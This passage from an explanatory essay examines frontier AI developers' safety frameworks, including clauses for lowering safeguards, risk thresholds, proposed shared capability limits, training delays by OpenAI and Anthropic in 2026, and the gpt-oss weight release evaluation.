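An increase of 10% would also be very hard to detect. If a new model raised novices' success at a laboratory task from 30% to 33%, a trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 people in total. So a developer could honestly report no measurable increase at every step.

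An absolute limit on risk would help more. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, says the company doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards under section 4.3, it would presumably still have to meet this standard. However, OpenAI decides what is acceptable using descriptive tiers and its own judgement. The lowest tier for cyberattacks includes help equivalent to "publicly available resources", which grow whenever somebody publishes a more capable model.

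OpenAI now proposes shared capability limits, which would remove the excuse that competitors are less careful. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. It also reports that outsiders can't verify the perplexity figures OpenAI wants to base the limits on. Until somebody can check those figures, each developer would have to trust the others' reports.

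### Has anyone used such a clause?

No developer is publicly known to have lowered its safeguards under one of these clauses, and OpenAI would have had to announce doing so. When its Astra model reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in September 2026, OpenAI said the model required stronger safeguards. That month it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called "a real competitive cost", and later said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its own safety standards. According to InfoCom, which cites TechCrunch, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incidents.

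Both companies were therefore willing to accept some delay while competitors carried on. These delays are better evidence than a promise, but they lasted weeks or months, and neither company faced a competitor selling an equally capable model with weak safeguards for a year. In July 2026, Anthropic still stated in its policy that the situation it worries about, in which careful developers pause and careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

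The closest known case, which didn't involve a clause, is OpenAI's release of the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They found that it was less capable than OpenAI's o3, which was below the High threshold, and that it added only slightly to the biological abilities of the open models already available. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the models. The comparison with o3 tied the decision to a fixed threshold, so OpenAI didn't depend on the argument from marginal risk. But the next developer to publish a model's weights could include gpt-oss in its baseline.
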